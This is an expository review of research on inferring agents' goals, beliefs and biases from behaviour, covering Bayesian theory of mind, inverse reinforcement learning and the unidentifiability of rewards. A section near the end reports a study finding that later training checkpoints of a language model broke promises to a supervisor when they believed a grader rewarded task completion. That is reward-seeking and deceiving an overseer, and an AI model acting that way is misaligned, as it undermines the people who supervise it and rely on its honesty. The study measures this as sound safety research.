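An observer who doesn't know what the walker has heard can treat the walker's beliefs as a second unknown. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, set out a framework for inferring beliefs and desires jointly. For a single action, the later and fuller version by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, amounts to

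p(g, b₀, b₁, o, s | a) ∝ p(g, b₀, s) × p(o|s) × p(b₁|b₀,o) × p(a|b₁,g).

Here b₀ and b₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after it makes observation o. The three factors after the prior describe what the agent can see, how it updates its beliefs, and how it acts on them. The observer multiplies such factors step by step over a whole journey. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows that if the agent knows everything about its surroundings, its belief equals the true state at every step, and the observer has to infer only the goal and the states.

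Suppose the walker is equally likely to want the café or the library, and equally likely to have heard about the road works or not:

| Goal | Walker thinks the street is | Probability of going left | Posterior after a left turn | Posterior after a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Open | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Café | Closed | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Library | Open | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Library | Closed | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

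After a left turn, the probability that the walker is going to the café is 0.80, and the probability that the walker thinks the street is open has risen from 0.50 to 0.61. The two conclusions depend on each other. If the observer then learns that the walker wanted the library, the turn is no longer evidence of what the walker believes about the street, and the probability that the walker thinks it is open returns to 0.50.

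### The food-truck study

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and their co-authors tested whether people make joint inferences like these. Sixteen participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

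Participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck wasn't on campus, so an observer who considers only the trucks present can't reach this conclusion.

The model considers many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs. For each one it plans a route, with a small cost for every step and a view that buildings can block, and it compares the plan with the student's path. The researchers compared it with two cut-down versions and with a rule of thumb that converts the direction of movement straight into ratings. In a second experiment, 176 participants saw only a path and had to work out where three food carts were. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings:

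| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in the second row makes the same mistake as an observer who assumes the walker knows about the road works. As one would expect, it can't predict judgements about beliefs, but it is also worse at predicting judgements about desires. The movement rule does as well as the full model on beliefs, but it needed ten fitted weights and was the worst of the four on desires.

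The 73 animations in the first experiment were variations on seven basic patterns, so they test the model less finely than 73 unrelated animations would. Within a pattern, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings, although those ratings varied little. Its predictions about beliefs captured some of the differences within a pattern. The study is strong evidence that people take an agent's possible ignorance into account, but weaker evidence that they do so as precisely as the model does.

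### When the agent knows more than the observer

In the second experiment, the agent could see things the participants couldn't. It preferred cart A to cart B and cart B to cart C, and either A or B might be closed. In one path, the agent looked at the north spot, went to the west spot, and came back to eat at the north spot. Most participants concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. The agent turned back because it had found A closed in the west. If the west spot had held C, the agent would have gone on to look for A in the east.

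The observer can learn from the walker's turns in the same way. If the observer hasn't heard about any road works and sees a committed café-goer turn right, the odds that the walker thinks the left-hand street is closed rise by a factor of 0.50/0.14, or about 3.5. If the walker is usually well informed, the street is probably closed.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied when people choose to learn by watching others. Players of a treasure hunt needed an amulet that only one of several wizards had. At each step they could explore or, at a smaller cost, watch another player who knew where the amulets were but might want a different treasure. In one map, people watched for an average of 2.9 steps, about as long as the other player's route took to reveal the right wizard. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for an average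 of 7.0 steps. Predictions from a model that infers the other player's goal and weighs the value of watching against its cost correlated with how long people watched (r = 0.83).

### False beliefs and temptation

A false belief is one of several reasons why people act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds that people's preferences can change as a reward gets closer. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward after delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55 dollars now, so the agent prefers 100 dollars today. If both rewards are moved 30 days later, the agent prefers the 110 dollars, which is now worth 3.44 dollars, compared with 3.23 for the 100 dollars.

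Some simulated agents don't foresee how temptation will change their choices. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who treats every deviation from the best plan as random noise might conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts and that Beth is careless.

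Other explanations fit the same paths. Beth's longer route leads past a noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Alice passed up a closer branch of the doughnut shop, so she may not have known that it was open, or she may like the farther one better. The researchers' program gives each combination of tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight a posterior probability.

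Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of the two paths in their own words, and most of the explanations matched ones the program could represent. The three explanations that people found most plausible for each path were also the program's top three. In both rankings, false beliefs and unusual preferences came above temptation, which explains the paths only if the café is slightly more attractive than the doughnuts. A separate group of 120 people, who had seen earlier visits to the café and knew that the agent's beliefs were accurate, rated temptation highest.

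In a third test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that many people don't infer preferences by counting choices, but the margin is too wide to conclude that most people would agree with the program.

### Users who misjudge the controls

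The walker is wrong about one fact, the state of a street. A person can also be wrong more generally about how actions change the world, like a driver who underestimates how far a car skids on ice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) lists three things an observer might then have to determine: the agent's reward function, the agent's beliefs about how actions change the world, and how actions really change it.

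Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that the observer knows the third and first estimates the second from tasks with known goals. An observer can't fit a subjective world model to recorded transitions in the usual way, because the record contains what happened and not what the person expected. The expectations appear only in the choice of actions. Let T̂(s'|s,a) be the subjective world model. The value that the person assigns to an action is

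Q(s,a) = Σ T̂(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

where the sum runs over the next states s', R is the known reward, V(s') is the value of carrying on from s', and γ discounts later rewards. The method adjusts T̂ until the recorded actions become as likely as possible under the Boltzmann rule.

One task isn't enough to infer T̂, because if a person is always heading for the café, the belief that every turn leads straight there would explain any turn they make. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and require a single T̂ to explain behaviour in all of them. They can also restrict T̂ to results that some action could really produce, which amounts to assuming that the person has confused one action with another.

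The method worked well in simulations with a known answer. One simulated user believed that a moving point had no inertia, and so overshot its targets or swung back and forth around them when steering it. The method recovered this belief. In a grid where the user had mixed up the direction keys, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the user's reward function, but succeeded once it used the learned T̂. Estimating the rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

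Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. In the subjective world model that best explained their actions, the game ran more slowly than it actually did.

The researchers used this model to correct the controls. When a player pressed a key, the program predicted the state the player expected next and fired whichever engine would come closest to producing it in the real game. This didn't require knowing where the player wanted to land. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without, and the researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't explain the difference. With help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried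 out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the correction helps, but only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The corrected spacecraft flew 30 per cent more slowly on average, which might help anyone with ordinary reactions, and the study didn't compare it with a spacecraft that was simply slower. Reddy and colleagues also note that people who understand the physics perfectly may still plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to compute. T̂ would predict players' actions whether they misunderstood the physics or simplified it, but explaining the physics would change how they play only if they had misunderstood it.

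The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs stay the same throughout the record. Players who are getting better at a game violate this assumption, and their early mistakes are weaker evidence of their goals than their later moves. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how an observer can infer such a learner's preferences. They consider learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, and learners who approach an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

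### A driver's world model and preferences

Records of everyday behaviour rarely include the agent's goals, so many observers have to estimate beliefs and preferences together. Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023) tried this in *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference*, using 1,027 drone recordings, averaging 13 seconds, of cars following other cars on a highway. Their model of a driver has 30 internal states and 60 basic actions. It combines preferences over the states with a world model of how the states change and what the driver sees in each. The simulated driver favours actions that it expects to lead to preferred states and predictable observations. Fitting adjusts both the preferences and the world model to make the recorded accelerations likely, but does not require the world model to be accurate.

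The fitted models predicted accelerations with an average error of 0.11 to 0.14 m/s². The best behaviour-cloning network had an error of 0.08, so the extra structure didn't improve prediction. In simulation, the models usually stayed in lane and never hit the car in front, but some versions drifted as much as 15 metres off course and didn't steer back.

The learned world model explains the drifting. In one version, getting from the undesirable states back to the desirable ones was very hard, so a driver who believed the model would see little point in steering back after leaving the lane. Real drivers surely don't believe this. They leave the lane so rarely that the recordings contain almost no examples of a recovery, so a false belief about recovery does not worsen the model's fit to the data. Changing the model's inputs to include a point on the road 30 metres ahead, which research on steering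 suggests that drivers use, reduced the drifting. This change kept the car out of the unfamiliar states but did not correct the false belief about them.

An observer can also add a prior on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated robots in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the estimated policy was more robust under a prior that the expert understood the environment very well. Such a prior suits skilled drivers, but it would hide the kind of error that the lunar-lander players made.

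### Learning to detect false beliefs

All these methods compute a plan for each belief the agent might hold. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer beliefs and desires directly, using simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and desires they knew. The simulation has 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as eating or studying. A pedestrian picks an activity, picks a place for it that they believe is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. Every place is open, but most pedestrians wrongly believe that three to five of them are closed.

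The network works in three steps:

1. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten past journeys.
2. It estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open by combining those journeys with five recent ones. If someone has stopped going to a favourite place, they may think it has closed.
3. It predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path alone. This restriction, called a bottleneck, lets an observer edit a belief or a desire and see how the prediction changes.

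Training used 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians, labelled with their true preferences and beliefs. The main test used combinations of false beliefs that weren't in the training data. The comparison methods included inverse planning with a movement rule close to the one that generated the routes. The figures show how often each method's first choice was the true destination:

| Method | 25% of the path | 50% | 75% | Full path |
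|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning with the movement rule | 24.8% | 34.0% | 48.3% | 94.4% |
| Network with the bottleneck | 19.4% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 51.9% |
| Same training, no bottleneck | 16.3% | 28.5% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| Network using the current path only | 12.5% | 25.8% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Most frequently visited place | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

The best network matches inverse planning halfway along the path but is 42 points behind at the end. Most of that gap seems to come from the last few steps. In the standard test, which used familiar combinations of beliefs, inverse planning led by 68 to 59 per cent after nine tenths of the path, and by 93 to 56 per cent after all of it. The full path includes the destination, but the network averages over all the steps and receives no signal that the journey has ended. So the gap comes mainly from the network's failure to recognise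 an arrival, and has little to do with understanding beliefs. The inverse planner combined the pedestrian's past visits with the movement rule, and didn't model beliefs at all.

The network's lead over the version without a bottleneck is also uncertain. When Doering and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and tested familiar combinations of beliefs, the version without the bottleneck averaged 25.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.6 per cent for the network with it.

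Detecting false beliefs was much harder than predicting destinations. The network scored 33 per cent on F1, the standard measure, which combines the share of reported false beliefs that are real with the share of real ones that the network finds. Reporting every place as believed open would score 0, and reporting every place as believed closed would score about 24 per cent, so the network had learned something, but not much. Scores rose to about 52 per cent in a version with many more false beliefs, which the researchers take as a sign that the main problem was a shortage of examples. But reporting every place as believed closed would score about 46 per cent there, so much of the rise may be due to false beliefs being more common.

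Editing the network's estimates halfway along the path gave similarly uneven results, because its predictions depended on the desires but hardly on the beliefs. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a typical profile for another activity raised the probability of that activity's destinations by about 14 or 15 percentage points on average, and by more than 30 with an artificial profile that contained no other desires. Editing the beliefs so that the pedestrian thought the true destination was closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never head for a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than a point.

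### Telling a false belief from an unusual desire

Suppose the observer sees someone go left towards the road works. This could be a café-seeker who hasn't heard about them, or a sun-lover who doesn't care where the street leads. Each goes left with probability 0.86, so the observer can only tell them apart by what they do after reaching the barrier. The café-seeker then knows that neither turn leads to the café and goes left the next morning with probability 0.50, while the sun-lover still goes left with probability 0.86. A right turn on the second morning therefore multiplies the odds that the person was a café-seeker with a false belief by 3.5, while four more left turns would multiply the odds that the person is a sun-lover by 8.7.

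What the agent could see also matters. If the junction has a large notice, a left turn is unlikely to come from ignorance. In the food-truck study, the student's change of direction is informative because it happens just when the far parking spot comes into view.

Some errors persist despite experience, as the lunar-lander players' did. The observer then needs to see the agent pursue different goals. A player who comes down too fast at one landing site might enjoy a hard landing there, but one who does so at all nine sites, including when trying to land gently, probably misjudges the spacecraft. The simplest test for Alice, who walked past the nearer doughnut shop, is to tell her it is open. If she still walks past it, she probably prefers the other one.

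Without a test like this, it is unclear whether a change in someone's habits reflects a change in beliefs or in tastes. Doering and colleagues' network could treat a sudden absence from a favourite place as a sign of a false belief because the simulated pedestrians' tastes never changed, but real people also get bored. For real data, the researchers suggest looking at events with a known announcement time, such as a disruption to a train service. If passengers change their routes only after the announcement, their beliefs probably changed, since there is no particular reason for their tastes to have changed at the same moment.

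## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

An observer who watched the walker for long enough could end up with a perfect agent model, one that gives the right probability for every turn in any weather and after any history. It still wouldn't contain the walker's goal. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Even if the observer knows the choice rule, many reward functions lead to the same policy.
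2. If the observer doesn't know the choice rule, every reward function fits the policy, including the reverse of the true one.
3. A preference for simple explanations doesn't pick out the true combination of reward function and choice rule.

### Many rewards, one policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that an observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. A trivial example is the function that gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested heuristics that favour the reward function under which the observed policy differs most from other policies. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to a 1998 paper by Russell and point out that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

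*Potential shaping* is a less obvious way to change the reward and keep the policy. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where R is the original reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. Imagine a bench halfway along the street to the café, with a potential of 5, while every other place has a potential of 0. Leaving discounting aside, the walker gains 5 on reaching the bench and loses 5 on leaving it, so the total for the whole walk stays the same. Someone who doesn't care about the bench and someone who loves reaching it but hates leaving it just as much will take the same route. (The potential has to be zero wherever a walk can end, or the walker could keep the 5 by stopping there.)

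Rewards can also shift between the possible results of an action. The café-seeker values the café at 1 and the other places at 0, which makes a left turn worth 0.9 and a right turn worth 0. Now take someone with no interest in the café, who values the square at 9 and the library at −2.25:

left: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9

right: 0.8 × (−2.25) + 0.2 × 9 = 0

Each turn has the same value as before, so this person goes left just as often as the café-seeker, but does so for a one-in-ten chance of reaching the square.

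In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that these two kinds of change, alone or together, account for all the ambiguity when the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β in a known environment. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its rewards than one that sometimes errs. If the walker always went left, the observer would learn only that left was better. But if a walker with a single fixed goal and β = 2 goes left 70 per cent of the time, left must be better by log(0.7/0.3)/2, or 0.42.

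Economists know this problem from "dynamic discrete choice", their name for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result on potentials to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. Both fields make the answer unique by adding a normalisation, such as setting the reward for one action to zero in every state. This selects one reward function by convention and is not evidence that the agent has it.

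This ambiguity is often harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, an application can tolerate it if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. An observer who only wants to predict turns at this junction can assume that the walker loves either the café or the square, because both assumptions give the same predictions unless the streets change.

### When the choice rule is unknown too

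Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. They call the choice rule a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find the planner and reward function that produced it.

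Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. For example, the walker might want only to reach the library, and go left on 70 mornings out of 100 from unbreakable habit.

Reversing both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation that fits the behaviour equally well. Someone who wants to reach the café and tends to pick the better turn for that goal behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid the café and tends to pick the worse turn for that goal. In the Boltzmann rule, the second person has a negative β. The café-seeker with β = 2 goes left with probability 0.86, and so does the café-avoider with β = −2.

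The same freedom affects the estimate of how often the walker wants coffee. Suppose the walker's goal is the café on some mornings and the library on the others. Each row below reproduces the record of 70 per cent left turns:

| β | Left turns on café mornings | Left turns on library mornings | Share of café mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 17% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 97% | 4% | 0.71 |
| −2 | 14% | 83% | 0.19 |

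In the last row, the walker usually wants the library but tends to choose against that goal. All three rows give the same probability for tomorrow's turn and the same log-loss, so observing more mornings of the same kind can't help us choose between them.

The record would be more informative if each goal belonged to a different group of people. An observer who followed each person for many mornings could distinguish β = 2, where the groups go left 86 and 17 per cent of the time, from β = 4, where they go left 97 and 4 per cent of the time. But the observer still could not determine the sign of β, because people who want to avoid the café or the library but tend to choose the wrong direction would produce the same two groups.

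This matters most to a helper who wants to act on the walker's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would. Whatever policy the helper follows, at least one reward function that fits the walker's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

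When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They look for the shortest descriptions of a planner and reward function that together give the observed policy.

Any such description must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code:

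- The agent has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In *anchoring*, for example, an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known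 puzzle about gambles, participants differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The comparison also assumes a programming language in which operations such as "find the largest" and "reverse the sign" are short. Part of their case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning a correct explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two have almost the same complexity even if the absurd explanations turn out to be longer than expected.

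### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to the same difficulty from a practical proposal to build AI systems that watch what users say and do, infer what they want, and help them get it. To isolate the hard part, he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what this person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because data and computing power are no longer limits, but he considered it far from solved.

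Suppose the walker's table includes a morning when the walker knows the café is closed, and the entry is "left". The table is the same whether the walker likes the street or has a habit they would be glad to lose.

Predicting an expert's behaviour more accurately doesn't settle which parts of it reflect the expert's goals and which are mistakes. If the aim is to copy the expert, the most accurate model is the best one. But a system meant to make better decisions than the expert has to keep some parts of the expert's behaviour and discard others. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought, because only a model of the expert's mistakes can be used to identify which parts to discard.

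Christiano accepts that simple error models like the Boltzmann rule have been good enough in narrow domains and may work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well defined.

### Assuming more, or asking

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals from behaviour. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, and suggests looking for a minimal set that would let observers infer the rest from data.

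At the junction, an assumption about the sign of β is enough to determine which goal is more common. If β is positive, the record implies that the walker wants the café on at least about 70 per cent of mornings, and if β is negative, on at most about 30 per cent. The size of β affects only how much more common that goal is.

Few people would doubt that β is positive for someone choosing between two streets. The assumption is riskier for agents that act against their goals only in some situations, such as a dieter who keeps giving in to doughnuts or someone with a false belief about where a street leads. An observer then has to know which situations those are, and a mistake about them can leave the observer confident in a wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

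An observer could simply ask the walker. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a small result in favour of asking. If two possible worlds would produce identical records but require different actions, any method that relies on the record alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. A direct and reliable statement of preference can distinguish the two worlds.

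Skalse and colleagues consider an idealised case in which a person repeatedly says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, making errors that follow the Boltzmann rule with a known β. With unlimited answers, the observer can work out the reward for every transition that can occur. If the person never makes mistakes, the answers reveal only how the person ranks the stretches, so here too some noise helps the observer.

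An observer can ask a person about their goals, but the answer is another action to interpret. Christiano's lookup table already includes what the person would say in reply to any question, and the problem remains open because people can misreport or misunderstand their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Asking helps to the extent that the observer has reason to trust the answers, and trusting them is an assumption about the choice rule. That trust is usually reasonable for a question like "Do you go left for the coffee?"

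### Learning the choice rule from known goals

If the goal and the behaviour are known, the choice rule is the only unknown. An observer could pay 100 people to reach the café and count how many go left. If 86 do, β is about 2, and the observer can use this value to interpret the turns of people who aren't being paid.

Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this idea on a larger scale. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner instead of choosing a particular bias in advance. One version learned from tasks with known rewards. Another, for when no rewards are known, initially assumed that the demonstrator was close to noisily rational and then adapted to the behaviour.

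They found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a network can only approximate planning, and replacing an exact planner with a network lost much more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a model to map behaviour directly to rewards.

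More capable networks may reduce the loss from approximate planning, but the method would still rest on two assumptions. The first is that people choose the same way when they pursue their own goals as they do in the experiment, although payment might make them more careful. The second is that the "known" goals are correct. The observer assumes that people who accept money to reach the café are trying to get there, which already rules out a negative β.

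### Changing the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity of rewards into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so it is harmless. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments, and an observer can eliminate it by watching optimal behaviour in sufficiently varied ones.

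Road works at the junction can distinguish two reward functions that years of observation on ordinary mornings could not. If every left turn now ends at the square, and the walker knows this, a café-seeker goes left only half the time, while the person who values the square at 9 goes left almost every time.

Some changes of environment are much more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned in one works in both, but learning only in the other leaves ambiguity that can cause failures when the layout changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses which environment to show the expert next, and gives the first guarantees on how many demonstrations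 such a method needs to learn a reward function that transfers to new environments.

These results assume that the observer knows the choice rule. If the observer doesn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies. A café-seeker who chooses well and a café-avoider who chooses badly will respond identically to the road works and to every other change. Changing the environment therefore answers the first premise of the argument but not the second.

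### Changing what the agent believes

An observer can sometimes change an agent's beliefs more easily than its environment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed language models' beliefs to find out whom the models were trying to please.

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave the same way.

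To separate the grader's influence on a model from the developers', the researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, about what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favours single quotation marks in computer code and the developers favour double ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader supposedly prefers, the grader has more influence than the developers.

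Changing only the belief about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that wants to please its users might infer that they like what the grader likes. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average, perhaps because the original model already did so and the training hadn't fully reversed that tendency.

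They then examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that didn't include safety training. In one task the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can complete the work only by breaking the promise:

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
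| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on coding style also grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed much less.

Comparing the parties helps to rule out the reverse explanation, that the model turned against OpenAI's leadership instead of favouring the grader. Such a model would also side with the grader in the table, but it should side with users against the leadership too, and that tendency hardly grew. A model equally opposed to users, the leadership and EU law would still fit the pattern. It's reasonable to dismiss this as far-fetched, but doing so relies on a prior about what training produces.

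This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have had side effects. In the early version, for example, broken promises fell well below their original rate under both sets of documents, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. Højmark and colleagues also note that their method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

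### Policy, goal and world model

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse planning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, recovering the world model from a policy and known goals.

Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals, including sequences of up to n steps such as "go to the café, then the library". The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short. With δ = 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to see the current state. If P is the true probability of a transition, an observer can then estimate it from the agent's policy with an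 error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a left turn that leads to the café with probability 0.9, the bound is:

| Longest sequence of goals, n | Agent at least 90% as good as the best | Agent at least 10% as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

So even a rather poor agent must carry accurate information about the world if it can handle long enough sequences at all.

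In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which it pursues. For example, the observer could ask the agent to turn left 20 times and let it choose between reaching the café at least k times and reaching it fewer than k times. If a good agent chooses "at least" for every k up to 18 and "fewer" from 19 onwards, this suggests that turning left leads to the café with a probability of about 18/20, or 0.9.

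The bound is undefined at n = 1, where the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. To reach the café in one step, the walker only has to know that left is the better turn, which would be true whether left led there with probability 0.9 or 0.1.

They also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The recovered world model still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sequences the agents had learned to manage.

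The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. The recovered model also describes the real environment rather than the agent's beliefs. To recover a subjective world model, an observer must instead assume that the agent performs well by the standards of its own beliefs.

Inferring any one of an agent's goal, world model and behaviour requires knowing the other two. Amin and Singh's result is that determining an agent's rewards takes several environments, and Richens and colleagues compare this with their own result that determining the environment takes several goals. An observer can give an adaptable robot a series of goals, but the walker's record contains only goals that the walker chose. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the world model is uncertain too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*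 (2025) therefore examines which actions remain possible for an AI system, given what the observer doesn't know about its world model.

### Are goals facts about an agent?

The discussion so far has assumed that the walker has a goal, even if no one can identify it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that there is no objective way to measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. In their view, such a measurement shows how well one formal model fits the system, and another could fit equally well.

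One of the measures Rajcic and Søgaard criticise is by MacDermott and colleagues. It treats a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard apply the measure to a mouse in a maze where every path leads into a black hole. Any movement fits the hypothesis that the mouse wants to reach the black hole, and whether the measure counts the mouse as having this goal depends on how the observer sets up the model. In a maze with cheese, the mouse might want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

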